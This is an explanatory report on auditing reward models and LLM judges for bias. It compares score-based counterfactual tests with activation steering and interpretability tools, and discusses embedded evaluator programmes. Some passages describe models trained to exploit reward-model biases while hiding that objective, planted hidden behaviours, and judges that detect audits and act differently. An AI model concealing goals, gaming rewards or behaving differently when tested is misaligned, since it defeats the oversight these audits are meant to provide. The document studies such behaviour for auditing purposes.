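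An auditor still has to know what each feature represents. GPT-4o described one of SARM's positively weighted features as concerning ethics, privacy and communication. The printed examples that activate it include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may therefore also reward a stock closing line. An auditor could test this by adding that line to a set of answers and measuring the change in both the feature's activation and the score.

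## Do scores and internals give the same answer, and what does each miss?

If score-only tests and internal measurements both work, they should agree on which traits a judge favours. Few researchers have checked this by applying both to the same model. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest such comparison, tested the scores of seven LLM judges and measured the internals of three of them.

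### Seven judges measured by score

Xu and colleagues took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had one of six language models answer each. They added cues that should make no difference to the grade. One question asks where a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is, and the answer is a forest. In one unfavourable version, the same answer ends with a note that only 19% of previous reviewers rated it as high-quality, while in the favourable version the figure is 96%. Other cues concern the author's identity, citations, tone, length, revision, and which AI model supposedly wrote the answer.

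The judges graded each version from 1 to 10 under instructions to be strict, which left room for grades to rise or fall. The table shows the average changes. Xu and colleagues also studied the internals of the first three judges.

| Judge | Average grade without cues | Change, unfavourable cues | Cohen's d | Change, favourable cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.71 | −0.853 | −0.58 | +0.243 |
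| Qwen3-14B | 5.53 | −0.935 | −0.65 | +0.175 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.61 | −0.870 | −0.60 | +0.152 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.48 | −0.685 | −0.47 | +0.098 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.39 | −0.610 | −0.43 | +0.082 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.42 | −0.545 | −0.39 | +0.065 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.27 | −0.360 | −0.35 | +0.020 |

Every judge lowered grades for unfavourable cues much more than it raised them for favourable ones. The last column leaves out two favourable cues that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's grades. One was a note about good reviews, which lowered grades by 0.46 points on average, while a note about bad reviews lowered them by 1.56. Llama may therefore be reacting partly to the presence of a review note, regardless of its content. A neutral note, such as one giving only the number of reviewers, would test this.

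Some of this may not be bias, since a note that reviewers disliked an answer is some evidence against it. Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 pairs for each of four cues, and the students rated the two versions almost equally. But the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that the answer was the same, while a judge sees only one version. Correctness is a firmer standard, because the notes don't change which answers are right.

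### Looking for the same biases in the activations

Xu and colleagues recorded the activation in every layer of the three smaller open judges, at the last token before the grade. Subtracting the original answer's activation from the altered answer's gives one vector per pair. Summarising these vectors over many pairs gives a bias direction for each cue.

Representing a cue by a single direction is a simplification. In Llama-3.1-8B, the main direction for a cue accounted for only 39% to 47% of the variation between pairs, while five directions together accounted for at least 83%. Xu and colleagues also computed directions using six methods, which fell into two families. Methods within a family gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Between families, the cosine was 0.55 to 0.65.

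Xu and colleagues fitted the directions only on pairs where the cue moved the grade at least two points the expected way. They reason that a pair whose grade stayed the same contains no bias to explain. But this selection means the scores and the directions are not independent evidence. The activation just before a grade holds information about that grade, so a direction fitted on large drops in grade will partly represent that a low grade is coming, whatever caused it.

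The pairs they set aside help show whether a cue that shows up in a judge's activations also changes its grade. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell altered answers from originals using these activations. It reached an AUC of 0.97 (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing). The same kind of classifier reached 0.84 when predicting whether the grade would fall by at least a point. Cues often showed up in Llama's activations without changing its grade. An auditor who relied only on a clear internal trace of a reviewer note would overestimate the bias, whereas comparing the grades of the original and altered answers would give the right answer.

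### Steering grades down and back up

To test whether a bias direction affects grades, Xu and colleagues added it to the activation in one layer while Llama-3.1-8B graded an unaltered answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets how far to move along it. As controls, they used random directions and the directions for other cues, with the same α. The table shows how far each of these moved the grades, in points. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that grades would have to move to turn one set of grades into the other.)

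| Unfavourable cue | The text of the cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Disreputable author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own direction changed grades 6 to 11 times as much as a random direction did. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and a random direction among that many is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to whatever determines the grade.

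The other cues' directions are a tougher control, and they moved grades 39% to 45% as far as the matching direction did. So each direction seems to combine an effect specific to its cue with a general lowering of grades. One would expect the general effect, because the directions were fitted on large falls in grade.

Steering also moved the grades about twice as far as the cue's text did, because Xu and colleagues searched for the α with the largest effect. They required only that at least 93% of the judge's outputs were still valid grades and that the ranking of answers held up at least as well as it did with the text. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can move grades, but not how much of the ordinary bias passes through it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest tracing the effect's path through the network as a separate test.

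Xu and colleagues then subtracted the directions while Llama graded altered answers that had lost at least two points. This closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the altered and original grades for the three cues they tried, and 45% to 54% on pairs they had kept out of the fitting. Having a language model rewrite the altered answers to remove the cue closed only 9% to 15%. But for two of the three cues, deleting the added note would have closed the whole gap, because the rest of the text was the same. They excluded that option because a deployed system wouldn't know which notes someone had added.

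The reported results for random and swapped directions cover only the experiments that add a direction. These controls matter even more for experiments that subtract one. Every answer in the subtraction test had lost at least two points, so any change that raised grades in general would have brought those answers closer to their original grades.

### Predicting which grades are unfair

Bias directions would help the operator of a judge if they could flag unfair grades on new material. Xu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on six of the benchmarks, using only how far each activation lay along the bias directions, and tested it on the other three. It predicted falls of at least one point with an AUC of 0.82. With five other choices of unseen benchmarks, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.83. A more complex classifier with more features did better on familiar benchmarks (0.90) but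 worse on unseen ones (0.75).

For comparison, a detector that read only the text had an AUC of 0.62 on the unseen benchmarks and 0.63 on the whole test set. This detector was GPT-4o-mini, which had to say whether a judge would mark the answer down without seeing any examples of the judge's grades. The experiment can't show how much of the linear classifier's large lead came from access to Llama's internals and how much came from training on Llama's own grades on six benchmarks.

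A text classifier trained on the same grades would be a fairer comparison, and it might do much better than 0.62. The type of cue is usually obvious from the text and helps predict the outcome. A note about bad reviews lowered Llama's grades by 1.56 points on average, while an emotional tone lowered them by only 0.07.

The judge's own grade would be another useful baseline. An unfairly marked-down answer tends to have a low grade, so a detector could use the grade without access to the activations. Gulati and Wunder controlled for this better in their earlier comparison, which tested a probe against the judge's own probability of "yes".

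An auditor who makes counterfactual pairs can grade both versions to see whether the grade fell, so they don't need a predictor. The predictor is for the operator of a deployed judge, who has only one version of each answer.

### When a direction and a test disagree

In Xu and colleagues' work, scores and internals agreed, partly because of how the researchers chose their cases. In Nadaf's tests of Skywork's reward model, the two appeared to contradict each other.

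Nadaf's library computes an internal direction for a concept, such as confidence, by averaging the differences in activations between paired texts with and without it. The concept's alignment is the cosine between this direction and the reward direction w. Nadaf then adds the concept's direction to an activation in different amounts and measures the slope, which is the change in reward per unit added. The library also runs behavioural probes, which compare the scores of a few pairs of texts that differ in one trait. The table shows the internal and behavioural results together. A negative d means that Skywork scored the version with the trait lower.

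| Concept | Alignment | Slope | Slope ÷ alignment | Closest behavioural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | Sycophancy, d = −5.82 (2 pairs) |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | Length, d = −1.13 (3 pairs) |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | – |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | – |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | Confidence, d = −2.08 (2 pairs) |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | – |

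All six directions point towards higher reward, but the probes show penalties for sycophancy, length and confidence. Nadaf suggests that the results for sycophancy differ because Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery.

There is a problem with the directions themselves, however. Confidence and hedging are opposites, yet both point upwards. The slopes don't provide independent support either, because slope divided by alignment is nearly the same for all six concepts. The reason probably lies in the layer. The library adds a direction at the layer it came from, which is the last one by default. At that point, the only remaining step is r = w·h + b, so adding αv changes the reward by

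α(w·v) = α × |w| × alignment

where |w| is the length of the reward direction. The slope is then just the alignment multiplied by a constant, apart from the effect of the final rescaling. Nadaf takes the straight lines in these experiments as a sign that Skywork represents the concepts linearly, but at the last layer a nearly straight line is guaranteed. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the later layers could respond to them.

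The same algebra shows that the alignments are closer to score-only measurements than they look. If h₁ and h₀ are the last activations for texts with and without a concept, then

average of (r₁ − r₀) = w · average of (h₁ − h₀) = |w| × |average difference| × alignment

Again ignoring the rescaling, the alignment is positive exactly when the texts with the concept scored higher on average. So Skywork must have scored the confident texts higher in one set of pairs and lower in the two probe pairs. The contradiction is between two sets of examples, not between scores and internals. Hedging and confidence can both have positive alignment if the contrasting texts were worse in some other way, such as being curt. Naive score comparisons have the same confounding problem.

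The probes are too small to be conclusive. With two or three pairs each, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08 at best for sycophancy, and about 0.2 for length and confidence. The sycophancy probe also compares an honest correction with flattering agreement on a false claim, so Skywork may have penalised the falsehood rather than the flattery. The length result has better support, because Fein and colleagues used many more pairs and found that a Skywork model penalised wordy correct solutions.

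In ArmoRM, by contrast, the alignments are all between −0.052 and 0.080, and the ratio of slope to alignment varies more than twofold between concepts. The simple algebra doesn't apply to ArmoRM because it has no single reward direction.

### Image reward models

A more successful comparison comes from models that score images, which developers use to train image generators and filter their output. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited several of these models for racial and gender bias in two ways.

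The first study used only scores. It compared how reward models ranked similar images that differed in the person's apparent race or gender. The match was imperfect, because earrings, facial hair or the background sometimes changed too. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". The ranking therefore did not reflect a stronger association between White people and positive descriptions.

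The second way needed gradients, which show how to change the random noise an image generator starts from so that the finished image scores higher. Magid and colleagues started from noise that produced a person of a known group, gave a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A photo of a doctor", and adjusted the noise to raise the score. As a baseline, they also optimised the noise for fine visual detail, using a formula that wasn't learned from data.

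The table shows the share of images of Asian, Black and Latino people that a classifier labelled as White after optimisation, averaged across the three groups.

| Optimised for | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 21.0% |
| Aesthetic score | 19.9% |
| Fine detail (baseline) | 19.6% |

The two measurements agree well here. HPS and ImageReward scores showed the clearest preference for White people, and both models changed far more images than the baseline did. Both ranked images of Asian people lowest and changed those images most often, in 93.2% of cases for HPS and 83.7% for ImageReward. PickScore's scores differed less by race, and it changed barely more images than the baseline.

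The classifier used CLIP, which is also one of the models under test and the starting point for HPS and PickScore, so optimisation might in some cases have changed the classifier's label without changing the person much. The printed examples do show obvious changes, however.

Optimising for PickScore, which looked fairly harmless on race, sexualised people more than optimising for any other model. It raised the share of images flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The racial comparisons could not have shown this, because none of their pairs varied how much clothing a person wore. Once an auditor knows about the problem, they could measure it from scores alone by using pairs that do. Gradients helped uncover it because following them changes an image in whatever way raises the reward, so the auditor doesn't have to decide beforehand what to vary. An auditor with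 only scores could generate many images and inspect the highest-scoring ones, but this is less thorough.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have also compared the two approaches on chatbots with secret behaviours. These chatbots were not trained to judge responses, so the results apply only indirectly to reward models.

The closest case is a chatbot that exploits reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films or include needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

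After being trained to conceal its objective, the model hardly ever revealed it to an automated interrogator. Two less direct methods also failed, though both had often worked before this training. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a text about an assistant that was behaving strangely.

The researchers examined the 20 SAE features that were most active on their training prompts. One of these was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by quoting a country's population in brackets, and also on the invented documents. But in the original Llama it responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the secret. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they did not test whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

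The black-box methods in this study failed to make the model disclose its habit of recommending films at the end of unrelated answers, but the habit continued, and counting the recommendations would have exposed it. A reward model cannot disclose or deny a bias, because its scores are its behaviour. The study therefore gives little reason to think that counterfactual pairs would miss a reward model's bias. It is more relevant to an LLM judge that might behave differently when it detects an audit.

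AI agents have also audited the original version of this chatbot. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, their success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the training data.

A broader test by an overlapping group favours black-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and opposition to AI regulation, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the planted behaviour.

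| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus other ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty was the worst of the white-box tools. The others did better, but mainly on easy targets. The five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of concealment training. The rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from example conversations.

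In some cases the investigator succeeded only with access to the internals. With chat alone, it never discovered the opposition to AI regulation in one group of models. When an SAE showed it features labelled "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", it asked the right questions. More often, as Sheshadri and colleagues explain in a summary of the work, the investigator used a helpful tool too rarely, could not tell the relevant features from the rest, or drew no conclusion from good evidence. These failures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might get more out of an SAE.

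The advantage of black-box tools may not carry over to reward models either. The best tool had models continue raw text without chat formatting, and it succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on models trained on documents. Those models can reproduce descriptions of themselves from their training documents. A reward model that learned from preference pairs to score bold text higher wasn't trained on any such description, and it doesn't generate text.

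Some of these tools also need access that an API judge may not offer, such as raw text completion. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise describes a method as black-box even though the method compares logits, the numbers from which a model calculates its token probabilities.

The benefit of variety does carry over. The extra ways of prompting were useless when the investigator chose each prompt itself, but they became the best tools once a second model supplied many prompts. An auditor with a fixed set of tests has the same weakness as that investigator, and searching for unlisted biases is a comparable remedy.

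### What each kind of measurement costs

Reading an open judge's activations takes little extra compute, because the run that produces the score also produces the activations. Interventions need another run for every change.

The table applies Nadaf's running times to 440 pairs, the number needed in the earlier sample-size example. It assumes that an A100 GPU rents for $2 an hour and API calls are as long as those in the example audit.

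| Measurement on 440 pairs | Time on one A100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grading each answer once with GPT-6.1 Sol | – | $6 |
| Grading each answer once with GPT-6 Astra | – | $31 |
| Layer projection | 37 minutes | $1 |
| Component attribution | 73 minutes | $2 |
| Training an SAE for one layer | 8 to 24 hours | $16 to $48 |
| Patching all 64 components | 220 hours | $440 |

Layer projection includes computing the scores of both answers, so a score-only test of the same open model would cost no more than $1. An auditor who wants causal evidence could reduce the cost of patching by testing a few components on all the pairs, or by steering along one chosen direction.

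Xu and colleagues' internal experiments took about 1,400 A100-hours, or $2,800 at the same price. Grading all 67,500 original and altered answers once would cost about $470 with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $2,360 with GPT-6 Astra. These costs are minor for a company auditing its own judge. It is probably harder to find people who can interpret the internal results, since a score difference is much easier to read than a list of SAE features.

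### Do findings on open judges apply to closed ones?

Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4.1's internals, so the best available evidence comes from comparing scores. In Xu and colleagues' study, all seven judges, open and closed, gave lower grades when the unfavourable cues were present. An auditor who had studied only the open judges would have correctly predicted the direction of GPT-4.1's bias.

The three judges whose internals Xu and colleagues examined also had the largest penalties, at 2.4 to 2.6 times that of GPT-4.1. They have 8 to 14 billion parameters, a size that suits research on activations. If such cues affect larger judges less, as these results suggest, studies of internals will tend to describe the more biased judges.

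The bias directions transfer only partly between models. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so Xu and colleagues used activations on 500 shared questions to rotate the three models into a common space. There, the directions for the same cue in two different models had cosines of 0.47 to 0.62, compared with about zero for unrelated directions and 0.91 or more within one model. Xu and colleagues expect a correction built from one model to have a weaker effect in another. Such a correction cannot be transferred to a closed judge, because the rotation requires the activations of both models.

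Reward models built from the same base model can also have different biases. HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP, but only HPS turned most non-White people White, according to the classifier's labels. The data people supplied to train each model seem to have mattered more than the shared starting point.

Open judges are therefore better for choosing which biases to test than for estimating the results. In *BiasScope*, biases found with a tiny open model still led GPT-4o to choose wrong answers.

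An open judge might also help choose which answers to test. A predictor trained on Llama's activations could identify answers that Llama is likely to mark down unfairly, and an auditor could send those to the closed judge first. This would work only if the two judges tend to mishandle the same answers. Xu and colleagues gave the same altered answers to Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1, so anyone with their data could check how closely the two judges' falls in grade match. If they match well, an auditor would need fewer calls to find examples of bias, but would still need a random sample to estimate the average size of the bias.

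## What can an outside auditor conclude about a judge it cannot open?

After testing a closed judge, an auditor must decide how much the results prove. The table separates three claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The bias exists on these inputs | "Bold text raised the grades of these answers" | A significant difference on counterfactual pairs |
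| The bias is small on inputs like these | "On customer-service questions, bold text changes the average grade by less than 0.2 points" | A random sample of such questions, and a range of plausible effects that stays within the limit |
| The judge has no serious bias | "This judge is safe to train with" | Evidence about every attribute and every kind of input |

An auditor can use scores to show that a bias exists or that any bias is small. Suppose the auditor grades 440 random pairs and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier example. The 95% interval is then the average gap plus or minus 0.14. If the average gap is 0.03, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.17, which rules out an effect of 0.2. If the average gap is 0.10, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24, which rules out neither zero nor 0.2.

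An auditor cannot conclude from scores alone that a judge has no serious bias, because the judge may be biased about traits nobody has thought to test, such as triple spaces, or on inputs nobody has sampled.

### What a perfect result proves

Sometimes the auditor counts failures instead of averaging gaps. A failure might be a judge switching to the wrong answer after the auditor adds an invented citation to it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect result is

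p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a judge passes all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Passing 300 trials therefore puts the bound at about 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 errors a month if the judge makes a million such comparisons. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. An auditor who tests 12 biases and wants all 12 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence needs to use 5.5/n instead of 3/n.

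The bound applies only to the version of the judge the auditor tested and the population the auditor sampled. Suppose the 300 trials were all in English and a fifth of the judge's work is in Portuguese. The judge could fail on every Portuguese comparison and still pass the test, so its overall failure rate could be almost 21%. More trials in English would not reveal the Portuguese failures.

Rare failures matter more when a developer uses the judge to select answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains something the judge greatly overrates. A random sample of 300 answers has only a 3% chance of including one. But a developer who generates 1,000 answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one would select such an answer for about 10% of prompts. Reinforcement learning also moves a language model towards whatever scores highest, so the answers that matter most may be ones that rarely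 appear in an audit.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A developer who learns from an audit that a reward model favours long answers will probably try to correct that bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the correction can push a language model towards exploiting a different bias. Biases are often correlated, and removing the reward for one leaves the rewards for the others in place. For example, a penalty on length also discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour answers that sound confident.

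They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs with each penalty. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
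| AUC for telling right answers from wrong by that confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

The experiment is convincing evidence that a length correction can do harm that a length test would miss. It is weaker evidence that the pressure moved specifically to confidence, which rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the model having less room to work out its answers. Lamparth and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty without matching it to a measured length bias, so it may have been too large.

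Lamparth and colleagues found another way that substitution might happen. They studied 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people asking whether they had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, though it had no clear effect of this kind in the training experiment.

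### Why the audit data can look the same

A correction can pass an audit and still go wrong. In an invented example, a reward model adds two points for length, and the correction subtracts them.

| Answer | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, careful and correct | 3 | 1 |
| Short, careful and correct | 1 | 1 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 2 | 2 |

In the standard theory of RLHF, training makes the probability of an answer proportional to

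(starting probability) × e^(score / β)

where β controls how close the language model stays to its starting point. With β = 1, consider a language model that starts out giving the two careful answers half the time each. Training on the original scores would make it give the long one 88% of the time. With the corrected scores it stays at 50%, and it is right in both cases. Another language model starts out split evenly between the long, careful answer and the short, wrong one. Training on the original scores would make it right 73% of the time, but the corrected scores would make it right only 27% of the time.

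The reward model and the correction are identical in both cases, so any test of them on a fixed set of answers gives identical results. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting language models that share every statistic from the audit data but turn out differently after training. The correction succeeds with one model, and with another it succeeds but has a side effect on a different bias. With the other two, it either makes the model exploit another bias or removes something useful. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

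Access to the reward model's weights would not solve this problem, because the weights are also the same in all four cases and the missing information is about the language model. But the theorem proves only that such cases exist, not how common they are. Ordinary tests are still useful. In the example, a test for confidence would have caught the wrong answer's high score, though it could not have predicted which language model would exploit it.

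### Testing the answers that a judge selects

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from language models trained on the original and corrected scores, if the tester measures both the answers' true quality and the other biases. They recommend using at least two unrelated starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-N selection is a version that takes less computation. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the tester keeps the one with the highest score.

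An outside auditor can test an API judge by having it grade 16 answers to each of 200 factual questions, then comparing the top-graded answer to each question with a randomly chosen one. This would show whether the judge selects for length or confidence, and whether its choices are more often correct. The 3,200 grading calls would cost about $22 with GPT-6.1 Sol, plus the cost of generating the answers. Whole-number grades would produce many ties, which would make the measured differences smaller. To check a correction to the judge, the auditor would need the owner to provide the judge both with and without it.

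Two published length corrections did worse under this kind of test than their audit results suggested. One subtracts the trend of scores with length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured longer answers before it. The other correction, which edits the reward direction, comes from *One Bias After Another*, some of whose researchers also worked on this paper. It improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

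Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, the true quality of answers fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better quality after training or selection but did not track a full set of other biases, and the other 13 did not measure the effect on quality. The standard is demanding, so some of these corrections may still have worked. Even a clean success wouldn't prove that a judge has no serious bias, because the results cover only the attributes that the researchers chose to track.

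### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. White-box access allows stronger, gradient-based attacks and lets auditors study a model's internals and retrain it. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. This would be especially useful for a reward model. If annotators chose answers with bold text more often, auditors could see that directly in the preference data, and could also see how often those answers were better in other ways.

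*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box tests as the minimum. They work on any model, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. For example, JudgeBiasBench ran the same items on 18 models, while the internal directions for a single bias matched only partly between different judges. The example audit of an API judge cost $199 and required only an ordinary account from the owner. An embedded audit needs the company's permission, and its rivals may not permit one.

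These positions are compatible, since a minimum can also be insufficient. Which one matters more depends on the claim. If an auditor reports that bold text raises a judge's grades, a skeptic can score the same pairs again, and access to the weights would add little. Showing that the judge has no serious bias takes much more than scores, and would be hard even with full access.

More recent arguments for access concern timing and company practices as well as weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, although some of the worst risks arise earlier, during development and internal use. By the time the model is finished, the reward model's preferences are already in the language model it trained. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper co-wrote, recommends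 continuous assessments inside companies, with detailed reports at least every three months.

### Judges that can recognise a test

The 3/n bound assumes that a judge treats test inputs like any others. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect a test, among the limits of outside testing. An LLM judge that reasons before grading could detect an odd pair of answers and grade it more carefully than usual. The provider could also train the judge on a public test set, or send a known auditor's queries to a different model.

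Counterfactual pairs are unusually easy for the provider to recognise because the two texts are nearly identical. Submitting them further apart in time would make them harder to spot, but would also give the model more time to change between calls. The auditor can avoid the problem by submitting only one version of each answer. For instance, a script could add bold text to a random half of 7,000 different answers. In the earlier sample-size example, 3,500 answers in each group were as informative as 440 pairs, and grading all 7,000 would cost about $49 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

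An auditor can also write new items and compare the results with those from a public battery. If a judge shows much less bias on the public items, the provider may have trained on them, although the new items could just be harder. Using an ordinary account and realistic questions makes the provider less likely to recognize the audit and treat it differently. None of these steps rules out cheating by a determined provider.

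### Public judges and private reward models

Testing a company's public language model as a judge does not test the reward model that trained it. The public model follows the auditor's grading prompt, while the reward model learned its preferences from data that outsiders haven't seen. Even one company's reward models can differ, as OpenAI found when it used ARGO on two of its own and got quite different rubrics.

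The trained language model offers some indirect evidence. If its answers are full of bold text, the reward model may have favoured bold, but the habit could also come from the example answers that the company used earlier in training. The reward model might even penalise bold text, if the habit was stronger before the reward model was used.

Reward models and other graders increasingly influence how language models behave. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Outsiders would therefore learn a lot from testing those graders directly.

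### What embedded evaluators can see

Two companies began giving outside evaluators more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who would observe models during training, and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they should see. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls into them.

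Those terms describe access by role rather than by system, so METR could presumably examine a reward model if Anthropic's risk teams can. Publishing the results might be harder, because Anthropic gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state whether they depended on redacted material.

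In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether training encourages it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, researchers |
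| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, outputs from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

None of these descriptions mentions reward models. OpenAI's general list of resources includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, which could include reward models. But each assessor gets only what OpenAI agrees its assessment needs. Apollo Research's work comes closest, because to find out whether training encourages bad behaviour, it must find out what the graders reward. Transluce will review tests for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, but those are tests of the language model's behaviour.

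Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that.

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. If it asked to run a set of bias tests on an internal reward model, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI allowed it. The results might stay private, because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing findings about internal-only models. They would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report.
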